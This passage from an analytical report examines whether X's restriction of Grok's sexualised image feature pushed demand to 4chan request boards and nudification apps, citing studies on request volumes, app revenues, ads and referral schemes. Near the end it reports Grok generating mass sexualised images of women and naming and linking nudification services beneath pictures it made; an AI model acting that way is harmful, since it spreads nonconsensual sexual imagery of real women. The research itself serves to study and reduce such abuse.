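Users who can't make such pictures ask others to do it. Of 16,876 requests on one message board, about three-quarters targeted non-celebrities. Face recognition found a matching picture in the same thread for 22.6% of the requests. The true figure is probably higher, because the software can miss small or unclear faces. If everyone X turned away went to this board and succeeded at that rate, each picture would need about 4.4 times as many views there as on X to cancel the benefit of X's refusals.

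*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) found a far lower rate on another 4chan board, where 62 of 17,702 requests for pictures (0.4%) received one between June and November 2025. The researchers analyzed only text, not images, so they probably missed some answers. Even so, both studies suggest that asking a forum is much less reliable than asking a generator that complies.

Cui and colleagues found that the 61 named users who had each posted at least five items made 20.7% of the total. Requests rose when the most active of them opened a new thread. Some refused to work on celebrities, and some asked for the target's name and relationship to the requester. Because strangers then know who she is, the harm to a private individual is worse than a count of views would suggest.

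Forum users can also learn to make the pictures themselves. Medeiros and colleagues followed the few users with fixed names and found 71 who began posting AI-made sexual images after taking part in other ways. Of these, 40 had previously exchanged messages with someone who taught the methods. This doesn't prove that the teaching caused the change, because people who already wanted to learn would have sought out teachers.

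They also suggest that some activity moved to 4chan after Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in May 2025. Mentions of tools and models on 4chan rose briefly in July and August. But their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they can't compare these mentions with the level before it.

The two studies of the adult requests board allow only a crude test of whether X's restrictions sent people there, because the two groups collected their data separately and the board was already growing in 2025. Cuevas and Ribeiro collected an average of about 1,480 posts and 126 threads a day between November 2024 and September 2025. Cui and colleagues collected about 1,960 posts and 89 threads a day in early 2026, after X had acted. Posts rose by about a third and threads fell by more than a quarter, so there is no clear sign of a large influx.

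### The market for nudification apps

Dedicated apps and websites are a more serious alternative than forums because they require no skill and no one else's help. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted more than 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. Lakatos and Mantzarlis estimate in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* that the industry earns up to $36 million a year.

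Neither figure measures how many pictures the sites make. Cui and colleagues cite prices as low as six cents a picture, at which $36 million a year would pay for 600 million pictures. At a dollar each, it would pay for 36 million, or about 100,000 a day. The number of pictures per visitor also varies, from none to perhaps dozens.

The figures for app stores have a similar problem. Harlan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, which searched Apple's and Google's stores for nudification apps. The apps it found had been downloaded 483 million times and had earned more than $122 million over their lifetimes. These totals don't show how many of the people who downloaded the apps used them to undress someone in an image.

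#### How people find them

People can find these services through ordinary search engines. Harlan and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which Google, Yahoo and Bing each returned at least one such tool in the first 20 results for relevant searches.

Advertising brings in others. Indicator found more than 25,000 advertisements for these tools on Meta's platforms in 2025. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* that many of the later ads came from repeat offenders who were easy to detect. The 2026 count of at least 11,000 covers only part of the year, so it doesn't establish that the problem is shrinking.

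Many services also reward users for recruiting others. Medeiros and colleagues examined six Reddit groups for AI-made sexual content and found 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned a nudification app. Two-thirds contained a referral link, which typically earned the poster free credits, and only one mentioned consent.

In October 2025 the most frequently mentioned app changed its terms to let it cancel rewards and take back credits. Mentions of it then fell sharply, and many of the rest were complaints about lost credits. Some users moved to other apps, but the drop suggests much of the promotion depended on the rewards. Payment companies and app stores could try to cut off that money without judging individual pictures.

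### How X compares

While the feature was open, X produced far more of this material than the forums did. The lowest published estimate for the surge is 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or 200,000 a day. The 4chan board averaged 588 items a day in early 2026. The 4chan items are more explicit, and X's total covers all sexualised images of women, not only abusive ones. But even if only one in ten of X's images was abusive, X still produced about 34 times as many a day as the board.

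The comparison with nudification sites is closer. Ten million visits a month is about 320,000 a day, so the sites could have made as many pictures as Grok did at its peak, or many fewer.

The speed of the surge is the best evidence that easy access creates new abuse as well as attracting existing abusers. The output of Grok's public account rose about fourteenfold from one nine-day period to the next, whereas traffic to the ten sites had barely changed over six months in 2025. If Grok had only drawn people away from those sites, their traffic should have fallen in January and recovered after X restricted the feature, but nobody has published the figures needed to check this.

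X also sent people towards the alternatives. *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, Patane's report for the network analysis company Graphika, describes about 45,000 accounts, very likely automated or inauthentic, that posted more than 74,000 advertisements for one nudification service on X between April 2025 and February 2026. Most of the posts Patane examined closely received little or no response. But some users asked Grok which app had made a picture or which was best, and Grok named and linked to services. Some of those questions appeared beneath pictures Grok itself had made. A network that restricts its own generator can reduce displacement by removing such advertisements and stopping its chatbot from recommending the services.
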